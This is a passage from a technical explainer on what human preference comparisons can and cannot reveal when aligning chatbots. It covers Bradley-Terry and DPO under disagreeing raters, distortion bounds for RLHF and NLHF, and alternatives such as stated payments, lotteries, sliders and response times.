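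Ordered answers may not settle which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose happiness $x$ is normally distributed, with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, and a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. The first group seems happier. But the answers would look the same if true happiness were $e^x$ instead of $x$, with the thresholds moved to match. The average of $e^x$ is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, which is 4.5 for the first group and 6.9 for the second. The ranking reverses because stretching the top of the scale favors the group with more variation.

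Bond and Lang used transformations they considered plausible to reverse standard results in nine research areas, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness (*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results*).

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that many of these reversals require people to use the scale very unevenly. In one of their examples, which uses American data from 1973 to 2006, the shares of "very happy" and "not too happy" people both fell as income per person rose. If the steps between answers are treated as equal, average happiness fell slightly. It would have risen only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" were more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". Even if the second step were zero, the increase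 would not be statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bond and Lang had found a significant reversal, mainly because their method also lets happiness vary within each category.

Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how uneven the steps are. They asked people in Britain and the United States to position the points of an 11-point life-satisfaction scale along a line. Their index of unevenness is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. The average was 0.17, and other methods gave values from 0.12 to 0.24. By the same index, reversing the result for chatbots X and Y takes 0.20, and reversing the income result takes 0.36. (Both examples use three categories, and Kaiser and Vendrik suspect that people use such short scales less evenly.)

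Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-analyzed more than 28,000 estimates from 73 papers on wellbeing. About 25% of results changed sign if the steps between ratings were uneven to some plausible degree, and about 60% did if any order-preserving labels were allowed. But roughly 95% of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level stayed significant at the 5% level under any such labels. The ratio between two effects, such as those of unemployment and income, could change substantially even when the steps were only mildly uneven. Average ratings of chatbots probably behave similarly, which would make them more trustworthy for the order test than for the size test.

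Medians avoid the problem because they are valid on any ordinal scale, but they often tie when there are few categories. For example, X and Y both have a median rating of "good."

### The same 60% can mean different things

Pairwise choices do not depend on the spacing of labels, but a pooled choice rate combines each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. Suppose response A wins 60% of choices against response B:

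| What people think | A's average lead in utility | Chance that a person answers the same way twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A by 0.41 but wavers | +0.41 | 52% |
| 60% prefer A by 1, 40% prefer B by 1, and nobody wavers | +0.20 | 100% |
| 60% prefer A by 1, 40% prefer B by 3, and nobody wavers | −0.60 | 100% |

A Bradley-Terry model gives A a lead of 0.41 in every row. In the last row this ranking is wrong, because B is better on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6). For example, A might be a shorter answer that most people find slightly more convenient, while B includes a warning that matters a lot to parents of young children.

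Asking people the same question twice can show whether they are wavering or disagree with one another, as long as they don't just remember their first answer. Repeating the question doesn't help separate the last two rows, which differ only in how much the minority cares.

Some inconsistency in people's choices would help. Suppose the people in the last row choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Those who prefer A by 1 choose A 73% of the time, and those who prefer B by 3 choose B 95% of the time. Because people express strong preferences more reliably than weak ones, A's share falls to 46% and B wins. However, the fitted lead for B is only 0.17 instead of 0.60. If everyone were three times as consistent, A would win again with 57%.

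Developers can't rely on this effect, because different populations can produce the same choice rate. A would also get 46% of choices if 20% of people preferred it by 5 and 80% preferred B by 0.74. In that population, A is better by 0.41 on average. Even unlimited anonymous choices between A and B would not show which population the developer has.

### Average reward as the goal

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) ask what a single chatbot should maximize when people disagree. They divide users into types, each with its own rewards, and assume that each type's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the types' rewards gives a ranking that the choices can determine.

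Raters' choices don't determine the zero point of their rewards. Suppose one type of rater has rewards of 1 for response A and 0 for response B, and another type has 0 for A and 3 for B. A rule that maximizes the reward of the worst-off type picks B if we add 10 to all of the first type's rewards, and A if we instead add 10 to all of the second type's. Neither addition changes any rater's choices. A weighted sum picks the same response in both cases, because each addition raises the totals for A and B equally.

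*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) supports weighted sums of people's utilities by citing a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes standard axioms of rational choice and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. The theorem does not determine the weights. Shirali and colleagues weight everyone equally but call the choice of weights a social and political question. The sum also requires a common unit for measuring each person's utility. With Bradley-Terry rewards, a person who answers more consistently counts for more, even if the outcome matters no more to them.

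Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average-reward ranking from anonymous choices. DPO instead learns to rank responses by Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a random alternative.

This can favor mediocre responses. In one of their examples, three equally common types rate summaries of different lengths:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward | Wins against each of the others |
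|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 50% against long, 49.7% against medium |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 50% against short, 49.7% against medium |

DPO prefers the medium summary, although its average reward is the lowest.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer collects. In another example, raising a third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses how DPO ranks the other two, even with unlimited data. To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from the answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each alternative appeared could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top answer for 136.

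### What annotator information adds

A little information about who gave which label already helps. Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of labels from the same person, who can remain unidentified. If people differ, the chance that one person would choose A twice is higher than the square of A's overall choice rate. In the 60% example it is 60% when people disagree and never waver, compared with 36% when everyone wavers alike. A model trained on the paired labels can estimate this excess, and from it the variance $V$ of the reward gap across people. The predicted choice rate then becomes

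$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V,$$

where $m$ is the average reward gap and $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Ordinary DPO uses only $\sigma(m)$.

For the wavering population in which B should lead by 0.60, the variance is 3.84, so the corrected formula gives B a lead of 0.88. This is too large, but closer to the truth than the uncorrected 0.17. In a simulation with three types, ordinary DPO favored responses in the middle of the range, while the corrected version favored those toward the sides, which had the highest average reward.

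An exact answer requires much more information. Suppose a representative of every type labels every pair. For a single type with a reward gap of $\Delta_u$, the odds of choosing the first response are $e^{\Delta_u}$. The odds that all types choose the first response, as against all choosing the second, are therefore

$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}.$$

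The exponent is the number of rater types times the average reward gap, so a version of DPO trained only on unanimous labels learns the average reward correctly.

But unanimity can be rare. If three of five types prefer A by 1 and the other two prefer B by 3, only 1.9% of pairs have unanimous labels. Those labels favor B by about 20 to 1, which gives exactly the right average gap of 0.6.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the other 98% cannot be used if there are more than three types and the loss depends on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give them. Any such loss that leads to the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A developer can accept an approximation, such as the correction above, or train a separate reward model for each type and average their scores. The second option uses all the labels but requires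 more training and storage.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous loss on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of rater, which preferred long, short and medium-length text. Reward models trained on anonymous labels ordered 89.6% of test pairs by average reward, compared with 93.9% for those trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. To get a unanimous label for each pair, they drew new choices from all three types until the types agreed, so the comparison doesn't count the discarded labels.

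Asking people directly how much they care also rewards exaggeration. If the majority in the 60% example claimed to prefer A by 10 instead of 1, A would win. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that holding a separate vote on each question removes this incentive, in a model where utilities are linear in a response's features. But such votes also discard the strength of each preference and use only its direction. The researchers do not consider misreporting a major issue for today's chatbots.

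### How bad can the result be?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply voting theory's measure of distortion to training methods. They define distortion as the average utility of the best permitted policy divided by that of the learned policy, in the worst case and with unlimited comparisons. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a separate Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies the gap in utility by a consistency parameter $\kappa$ that is the same for everyone. (They write it as $\beta$, which earlier sections use for the strength of the KL penalty.) They analyze one prompt at a time, so the results ignore trade-offs between prompts.

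If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible responses.

| Consistency $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
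| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

Distortion rises with consistency because consistent choices reveal less about strength.

The proof uses a population in which all responses look equally good in comparisons. With $\kappa = 5$, let 2.5% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.01. The small group almost always picks the special response, while the large group picks against it only slightly more than half the time, so every response wins half of its comparisons against every other. The special response has about 2.5 times the average utility of the rest, but no method can identify it from the comparisons.

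Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a single reward model. NLHF looks for a policy that wins at least half of the time against any rival within a set KL divergence of the starting model. DPO gives the same results as RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
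|---|---|---|
| NLHF | $D(\kappa)$, about $\kappa/2$ when $\kappa$ is large | $D(\kappa)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | at most $D(\kappa)^2$, and at least about $\kappa$ when $\kappa$ is large | grows at least exponentially with $\kappa$, and can be unlimited for some ways of choosing pairs |

The proof for NLHF is short. Because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, straight lines can bound it. For any two policies $x$ and $y$ with average utilities $\bar u(x)$ and $\bar u(y)$,

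$$\text{win rate of } x \text{ over } y - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \kappa\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\,\bar u(x) - \ell\,\bar u(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac{1}{2}}{\kappa}.$$

Let $x$ be the NLHF policy and $y$ the best permitted one. NLHF wins at least half the time against $y$, so the right side can't be negative. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell) = D(\kappa)$ times NLHF's.

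RLHF can do much worse because it gives each response one score, based mostly on the pairs common in the data. Suppose $\kappa$ is 10 and nearly all comparisons involve a response $c$ that the starting model almost never writes. Most people value $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but 2 in 10,000 value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Both $a$ and $b$ almost always lose to $c$, but $b$ loses slightly less often because of that small minority, so RLHF scores $b$ above $a$. The KL limit keeps the chatbot from writing $c$ often, so it mostly writes $b$, although the average utility of $a$ is about 500 times that of $b$.

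This extreme example works only if $c$ appears in the comparisons roughly 21,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$. The bounds describe the worst case and don't predict how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They do point to a practical risk in collecting comparisons on responses very different from those the chatbot will write. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, which fits a single Bradley-Terry model to all users' choices and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

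NLHF doesn't solve the 60% problem either. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 60% majority values A at ⅓ and B at 0, and the 40% minority values B at 1 and A at 0. If raters always choose the option they value more, A wins 60% of choices and NLHF picks it. But A's average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.4, twice as high, so the distortion is 2.

A company that knows something about its users can give different users different responses. If it could recognize the two groups in this example, it could give A to the majority and B to the minority, for an average of 0.6. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method for groups that may overlap, such as parents and doctors. It learns from one comparison per user and approaches the limit $D(\kappa)$ within every group at once. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that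 the KL limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1. If the groups are unrelated to people's preferences, the guarantee is no better than before.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and used other ratings to measure utility. The method's distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

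## What can comparisons never reveal, however many are collected?

If people's answers depend only on which of two responses to a prompt is better, no number of comparisons can reveal how much one prompt matters relative to another. This is true even when one person with settled views gives all of the feedback.

### The impossibility proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always find the model a developer would prefer. In the earlier example, model A corrects a medical error and model B is slightly better on two other prompts. Suppose two developers label the same responses. One runs a general chatbot, and the other runs a chatbot for writing fiction, where a medical error hardly matters.

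| Prompt | Better response | Value to the first developer | Value to the second developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A's | 100 | 0.3 |
| First style question | B's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second style question | B's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Better model overall | | A, by 99.6 | B, by 0.1 |

Both developers prefer A's response to the medical question and B's responses to the other two, so they label every comparison identically. A million more labels would be identical too. An algorithm that receives the same data produces the same model, so it must fail one of the developers. (The published proof uses two prompts, but the reasoning is the same.)

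The proof assumes that the developer must choose between A and B. If training could produce a model with A's medical answer and B's other two answers, comparisons would be enough to find it. In practice, training keeps a model close to its starting point, so it can't improve every answer at once.

This limit applies only when each comparison stays within one prompt. The question "Would you rather correct the medical error or improve both of the other answers?" covers several prompts, and a single reply would be enough to tell the developers apart, even though only two replies are possible. But people find it hard to compare whole models in this way. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that an annotator might need weeks to decide between two chatbots.

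What the developer needs is a set of rewards that add up correctly across prompts. Whitfill and Slocum show that such rewards exist if the developer's preferences between models obey standard axioms of rational choice. Two sets of rewards, $r$ and $r'$, then rank all models the same way exactly when

$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

The multiplier $a$ must be the same for every prompt, although the constant $b(x)$ can vary. Noiseless comparisons are equally consistent with a separate multiplier for each prompt, so they can't pass the trade-off test.

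### Do choice rates solve the problem?

The impossibility proof's assumption most open to challenge is that labels contain no noise. Real choices are noisy, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) confirms that, under the Bradley-Terry model, how often people choose one option over another reveals how strongly they prefer it. The proof therefore doesn't apply if the Bradley-Terry model holds with the same amount of noise on every prompt.

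Whitfill and Slocum reply that choice rates can badly misrepresent importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Both choice rates are near 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important.

Suppose the spelling correction is worth 0.2 and wins 95% of choices, which is a reward gap of 2.94. If the medical correction is worth 100, its gap should be 500 times as large, and people should pick the dangerous answer about once in $10^{639}$ choices, which is too rare to measure. If people click the wrong button 1% of the time, the medical correction wins 99% of choices, and its estimated gap is only 1.6 times that of the spelling correction.

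The problem is worse for subtle errors. If few annotators notice that the advice is dangerous, the correction might win only 60% of choices. The estimated gap for the dangerous advice would then be about a seventh of the gap for the spelling mistake.

The reply is weaker for improvements that are about equally easy to notice, such as several changes to the tone of one answer. The more valuable of these changes may well be chosen more often. So choice rates can be a reasonable guide to the size of an improvement within one kind of prompt but a poor one across different kinds.

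Another difficulty remains even if the Bradley-Terry model fits every choice perfectly. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider people who choose in proportion to utility:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u(y_1)}{u(y_1)+u(y_2)}.$$

If $u = e^r$, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. Choices therefore can't show whether a person's utility is $r$ or $e^r$. Rewards of 0, 1 and 3 could represent utilities of 0, 1 and 3, or of about 1, 2.7 and 20. In the second case, multiplying every utility on one prompt by ten changes no choice rate, so the choices again don't show how important the prompt is. Developers who use choice rates to make trade-offs between prompts have to assume a formula relating choices to utility, which the choices can't confirm.

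### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Surveys with random prices ask for a yes or no, but here the annotator states an amount. If $w$ is the payment for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, training minimizes

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2 .$$

They prove that this leads to the best available model if the data cover every prompt and response and if each extra dollar is worth the same to the annotator. Money provides the common scale that comparisons lack, so a \$5 improvement on one prompt is worth as much as five \$1 improvements on others.

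Five annotators, who were undergraduates and experienced freelancers, made more than 25,000 such judgements on conversations from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. Naming an amount reportedly took roughly 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. One pair with a high value, 6.34, consisted of a full answer to a question about data structures and a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value, 0.13, both responses correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative.

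Annotators earned about \$15 an hour and never paid for a response, so the amounts they gave were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which stated and real payments differed little. If annotators exaggerate every amount by the same factor, the ranking of models stays the same, but if they exaggerate mainly on safety questions, perhaps to seem responsible, training gives those questions too much weight.

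The amounts also depend on who answers. To correct for differences in wealth and habit, Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, but this also removes real differences in how much people care. An annotator who doesn't have the medical problem in the prompt may also value a correct answer less than the person who asked. When they gave some pairs to several annotators, agreement was about 67%.

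Whitfill and Slocum tested the labels by comparing ordinary DPO with CDPO, a version that trains on the payments. CDPO predicted payments on new pairs with 55.92% lower mean squared error. They conclude that payments add information and that the Bradley-Terry model captures preference strength poorly.

This test favors CDPO because it uses the same kind of label and the same kind of error as CDPO's training. It also lacks a simple baseline, such as predicting zero for every pair. Suppose DPO's predicted gaps vary as much as the payments but are unrelated to them, and the order within each pair is random. DPO's error is then twice the variance of the payments, and the zero baseline would cut it by 50%. The real case may be close to this, since DPO scored the preferred response higher in only 51.1% of new pairs in a later experiment on the same dataset. Much of the 55.92% could therefore come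 from CDPO predicting gaps closer to zero.

Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model requires payments to follow a logistic distribution, while the real distribution is more peaked. This seems mistaken, because the model makes the noise in judgements of a single pair logistic but doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary from pair to pair.

### Do payments lead to better models?

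The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment in which two models differed on only three prompts. Annotators compared the responses, named payments, and judged which model they preferred overall. Whitfill and Slocum then checked which model each training method would favor. In 90.3% of 401 cases, CDPO favored a model that the annotator liked at least as much as the other, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

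The methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages imply that the annotator had no preference in 12 of these, agreed with CDPO in 32 and with DPO in 4. This test is better than predicting payments, because the final judgement is about whole models. But the same person gave both kinds of answer and may have compared the models by adding up the payments. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

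In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the true utilities. CDPO learned from the exact utility gap in each pair, while DPO learned only from the gap's sign. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward, and after 2,000 training steps it was already ahead of DPO after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large gaps. Because the labels contained no human error, this shows how useful perfect information about the size of the gaps would be.

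The third experiment used the human payments to train a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
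| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. CDPO was no better at picking the preferred response overall, but it did better where more was at stake and worse on style. This is weak evidence, though. Guessing would pick the preferred response half the time, so neither model had learned much. The style results equal 6/9 and 5/9, so that group may have been very small.

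The results also varied greatly with the KL penalty $\beta$, which is 0.1 in the table. At 0.01, CDPO favored the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%. At 0.25, each did so only 34% of the time. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods differed by less than half a percentage point.

### One strategy for many questions

The proof with two developers shows that comparisons can lead to the wrong model, but not how much worse that model can be. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes training on human feedback as approximation with limited information, so a model might come close to the best one even if the data can't identify which model is best. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can also be far worse than the best one.

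They assume that a language model learns a set of strategies in its first training on large amounts of text, and that later training only changes which strategy it uses for which question. The model can't tell all questions apart, so each strategy has to serve many questions. This makes training resemble an election in which the questions are voters and the strategies are candidates.

In a simple case based on their example, a model can't distinguish two easy questions from a hard one, so it has to use the same strategy for all three. It can answer directly, check its work carefully, or try every possibility:

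| Strategy | First easy question | Second easy question | Hard question | Total utility | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4 of 6 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 of 6 |
| Exhaustive | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 6 |

RLHF picks the direct strategy because it wins the most comparisons. The careful strategy has the highest total utility but is never anyone's first choice. Voting theorists call such an option a compromise candidate. Borda count hid the best summaries in a similar way when raters disagreed, but here one person can make all the judgements.

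If only the direct and careful strategies are available, the careful one has the higher average utility whenever more than 11% of questions are hard, but it wins most comparisons only if more than 50% are hard. When the share of hard questions is between 11% and 50%, most comparisons favor the direct strategy even though its average utility is lower.

The general theorem covers any starting model and any algorithm, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons. If there are far more questions than the model can tell apart, then for some utilities the best available model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least like $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of strategies.

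A case with 100 strategies shows the main step of the proof. Suppose the questions fall into ten equally large groups that the model can't distinguish, and a different strategy ranks first in each group. The algorithm must choose how often the model uses each strategy, based only on the rankings. The model will use at least one of the ten top-ranked strategies no more than a tenth of the time. Now suppose this strategy has a utility of 1 in the group where it ranks first and every other strategy has a utility of almost 0 there, while in the other groups every strategy has a utility of about 0.01. The rankings are still the same. A model that always used the neglected strategy would have an average utility of 0.109, but the trained model gets at most 0.019, which is 5.7 times lower.

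The proof constructs this worst case after the algorithm has made its choice, so the result doesn't predict the loss for a typical chatbot. Zhao and colleagues prove a larger bound, proportional to $m$, for people who choose in proportion to utility. Noise helps less here because these people's choices depend only on ratios of utilities, which don't show how much is at stake on each question.

### Why reasoning may suffer more

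Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to affect reasoning more than instruction following or safety training. Good reasoning often depends on habits such as backtracking, or abandoning a line of thought and trying another. Backtracking makes an answer longer, and a model can't know beforehand when it will need to do it. Backtracking is therefore a compromise candidate, a little worse on many questions and much better on a few. Following an instruction, by contrast, usually improves the individual answer, so it also tends to win comparisons.

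Researchers found that when the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 backtracked on mathematics and logic problems, the vast majority of its attempts served no purpose. They then chose two correct answers to each of 50 questions, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, acting as an annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases.

This supports only half of the argument, because both answers in every pair were correct. The experiment left out cases in which backtracking fixes a wrong answer, where an annotator would probably prefer the answer that backtracks. Whether comparisons discourage backtracking overall depends on how common those cases are, and Zhao and colleagues did not train a model to find out. The problem matters most for tasks such as research reports and trip planning, where a program can't check the final answer.

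One remedy is coarser feedback. If annotators call two answers a tie unless one is better by more than 0.2, the careful strategy ties with the direct one on the easy questions and beats it on the hard one. Zhao and colleagues caution that this works only where a rough notion of success is enough.

They consider adding a few judgements of size more promising, such as flagging especially poor responses. They cite a voting method that keeps the loss below a constant factor, using a number of these judgements proportional to $\log^2 m$. However, the judgements must reflect true utility, and how to collect them well is an open question.

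### Choices between lotteries

Lotteries can reveal the size of a preference even when the judge makes no errors. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between a guaranteed outcome and a lottery between a better one and a worse one. The researcher varies the probability of the better outcome until the person is indifferent.

In the burn example, the judge could choose between response C for certain and a lottery that gives D with probability $p$ and A otherwise. She is indifferent when

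$$p = \frac{u(C)-u(A)}{u(D)-u(A)} = \frac{0.71-0.30}{0.95-0.30} \approx 0.63 .$$

The same question about B gives a probability of 0.49. If A has utility 0 and D has utility 1, these probabilities are the utilities of C and B. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) relates this to von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which preferences between guaranteed outcomes determine only the order of those outcomes, but preferences between lotteries can also determine how far apart their utilities are.

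A lottery over responses to a single prompt passes the size test but not the trade-off test, because each prompt still has its own multiplier. To pass both, the lottery has to span prompts. For example, a developer could ask whether someone would rather have a guaranteed improvement in style on one prompt or a small chance of correcting the medical error on another. If the style improvement has a value of 0.2 and the correction a value of 100, the person would be indifferent when that chance is 0.2%, and few people can judge such small probabilities well.

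The method assumes that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, and they often don't. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain \$1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of \$5 million to an 11% chance of \$1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$, and the second implies the opposite.

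The experiments so far mostly concern money. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) used the standard gamble, with prizes of up to €5,000, to estimate a separate utility function for each of 15 participants. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between 13 pairs of lotteries to instruct an AI agent, which then made similar choices for them. Whitfill and Slocum list lottery choices between chatbot responses as future work.

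### Adjusting one option until two are equal

Another approach is to let people adjust one option until they like it exactly as much as another. *Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (Xu, McRae and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a \$2 bus ride that takes 40 minutes and a taxi that takes 10. The person moves a slider to the taxi fare that makes the two equally attractive. A choice at one fixed fare would show only whether that fare is too high.

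This requires something that can vary continuously, such as waiting time. A developer could ask how many extra seconds someone would wait for D instead of B, but can't gradually turn a wrong medical answer into a right one. The waiting times are comparable across prompts if a second of waiting is equally bad on all of them.

The best evidence for the method's efficiency is a simulation. Xu and colleagues simulated learning how people perceive similarity between items with 50 features, assuming error-free answers. Reaching a set accuracy took about 600 slider answers, but at least 1,000 comparisons or rankings. The slider therefore saves time only if each adjustment takes less than about 1.7 times as long as a comparison or ranking. The simulation also tested judgments of similarity rather than preference.

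Real people don't always move a slider far enough. Kaiser and Lepinteur started the sliders in their life-satisfaction survey at random positions, which let them estimate how far people fell short and adjust the answers. Suppose a person's true answer for the taxi is \$20, but they move the slider only 90% of the way. Starting from \$0, they stop at \$18, and starting from \$40, they stop at \$22. If every slider starts at zero, as in the taxi example, all the answers will be too low. With random starting points, the researcher can see that a tenth of the starting position remains in each answer and correct for it.

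### Response times

People often decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the time they take may reveal its size. The usual model is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary at $a$ or $-a$ and the person chooses. The average rate of this buildup, $v$, is the difference in utility.

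*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas, where $Z$ is 1 if the person picks the first option and −1 otherwise, and $T$ is the decision time:

$$P(Z=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a\tanh(av)}{v}, \qquad \frac{v}{a} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} .$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a different unit. With $a = 1$, the model predicts:

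| Difference in utility | Chance of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Increasing the difference from 2 to 4 hardly changes the choices but nearly halves the response time. Response times are therefore most informative where choices are almost unanimous. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* reports that, in simulations based on three real datasets, using response times identified the best option more reliably than using choices alone.

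Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that when preferences are estimated from choices alone, the error grows exponentially with the strength of the preferences, and that adding response times makes it grow far more slowly. Their experiments used synthetic data and a partly synthetic image task.

Response times might also help when anonymous raters disagree. In an earlier example, 60% of people preferred response A by 1 and 40% preferred B by 3, so B was better by 0.6 on average. Under the drift-diffusion model with $a = 1$, A still gets 53% of choices, but people who prefer B decide in less than half the time. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, weight each choice by its response time. They prove that, even if each person makes only one choice, the weighted average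 equals the population's average preference, which can't be recovered from those choices alone.

The weight of a quick choice is roughly $1/t - 1$ when $a = 1$. Compared with a choice made in 0.5 units of time, one made in 0.2 counts about four times as much and an accidental click after 0.05 counts about 19 times as much, so a few careless annotators could distort the average.

The method also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding. With a utility difference of 2, an annotator takes 0.48 units of time on average if her boundary is 1, and 1.00 if it is 2. An annotator with a boundary of 1 and no preference also takes 1.00 on average, so a cautious annotator can look indifferent.

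Echenique and colleagues tested the method on people's choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. It matched a version that knew the boundary, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data they used. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) notes that experiments often have usable time stamps even if nobody planned to study response times. But according to Echenique and colleagues, the standard datasets for training chatbots don't yet record them.

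People comparing chatbot responses can spend much longer reading than deciding. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* assumes that the time people need to take in the options is constant, but Sawarni and colleagues note that it may depend on the text.

The best test of response times on real chatbot feedback found no benefit. In their MultiPref experiment, Kaufmann and colleagues also used response times to measure preference strength, comparing them only within an annotator's own answers and among texts of similar length. The annotators had also filled in other ratings and justifications, which may have hidden the time they needed for the choice itself. With simulated response times, the same method had matched the Bradley-Terry model using only 61% to 83% of the data.

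Cleaner timing would not fully answer the objection about spelling mistakes and dangerous advice. Annotators can spot an obvious spelling mistake at once but may need minutes to recognize that medical advice is dangerous. If speed measures how easily people notice a difference, response times would make the spelling mistake look more important than the dangerous advice.
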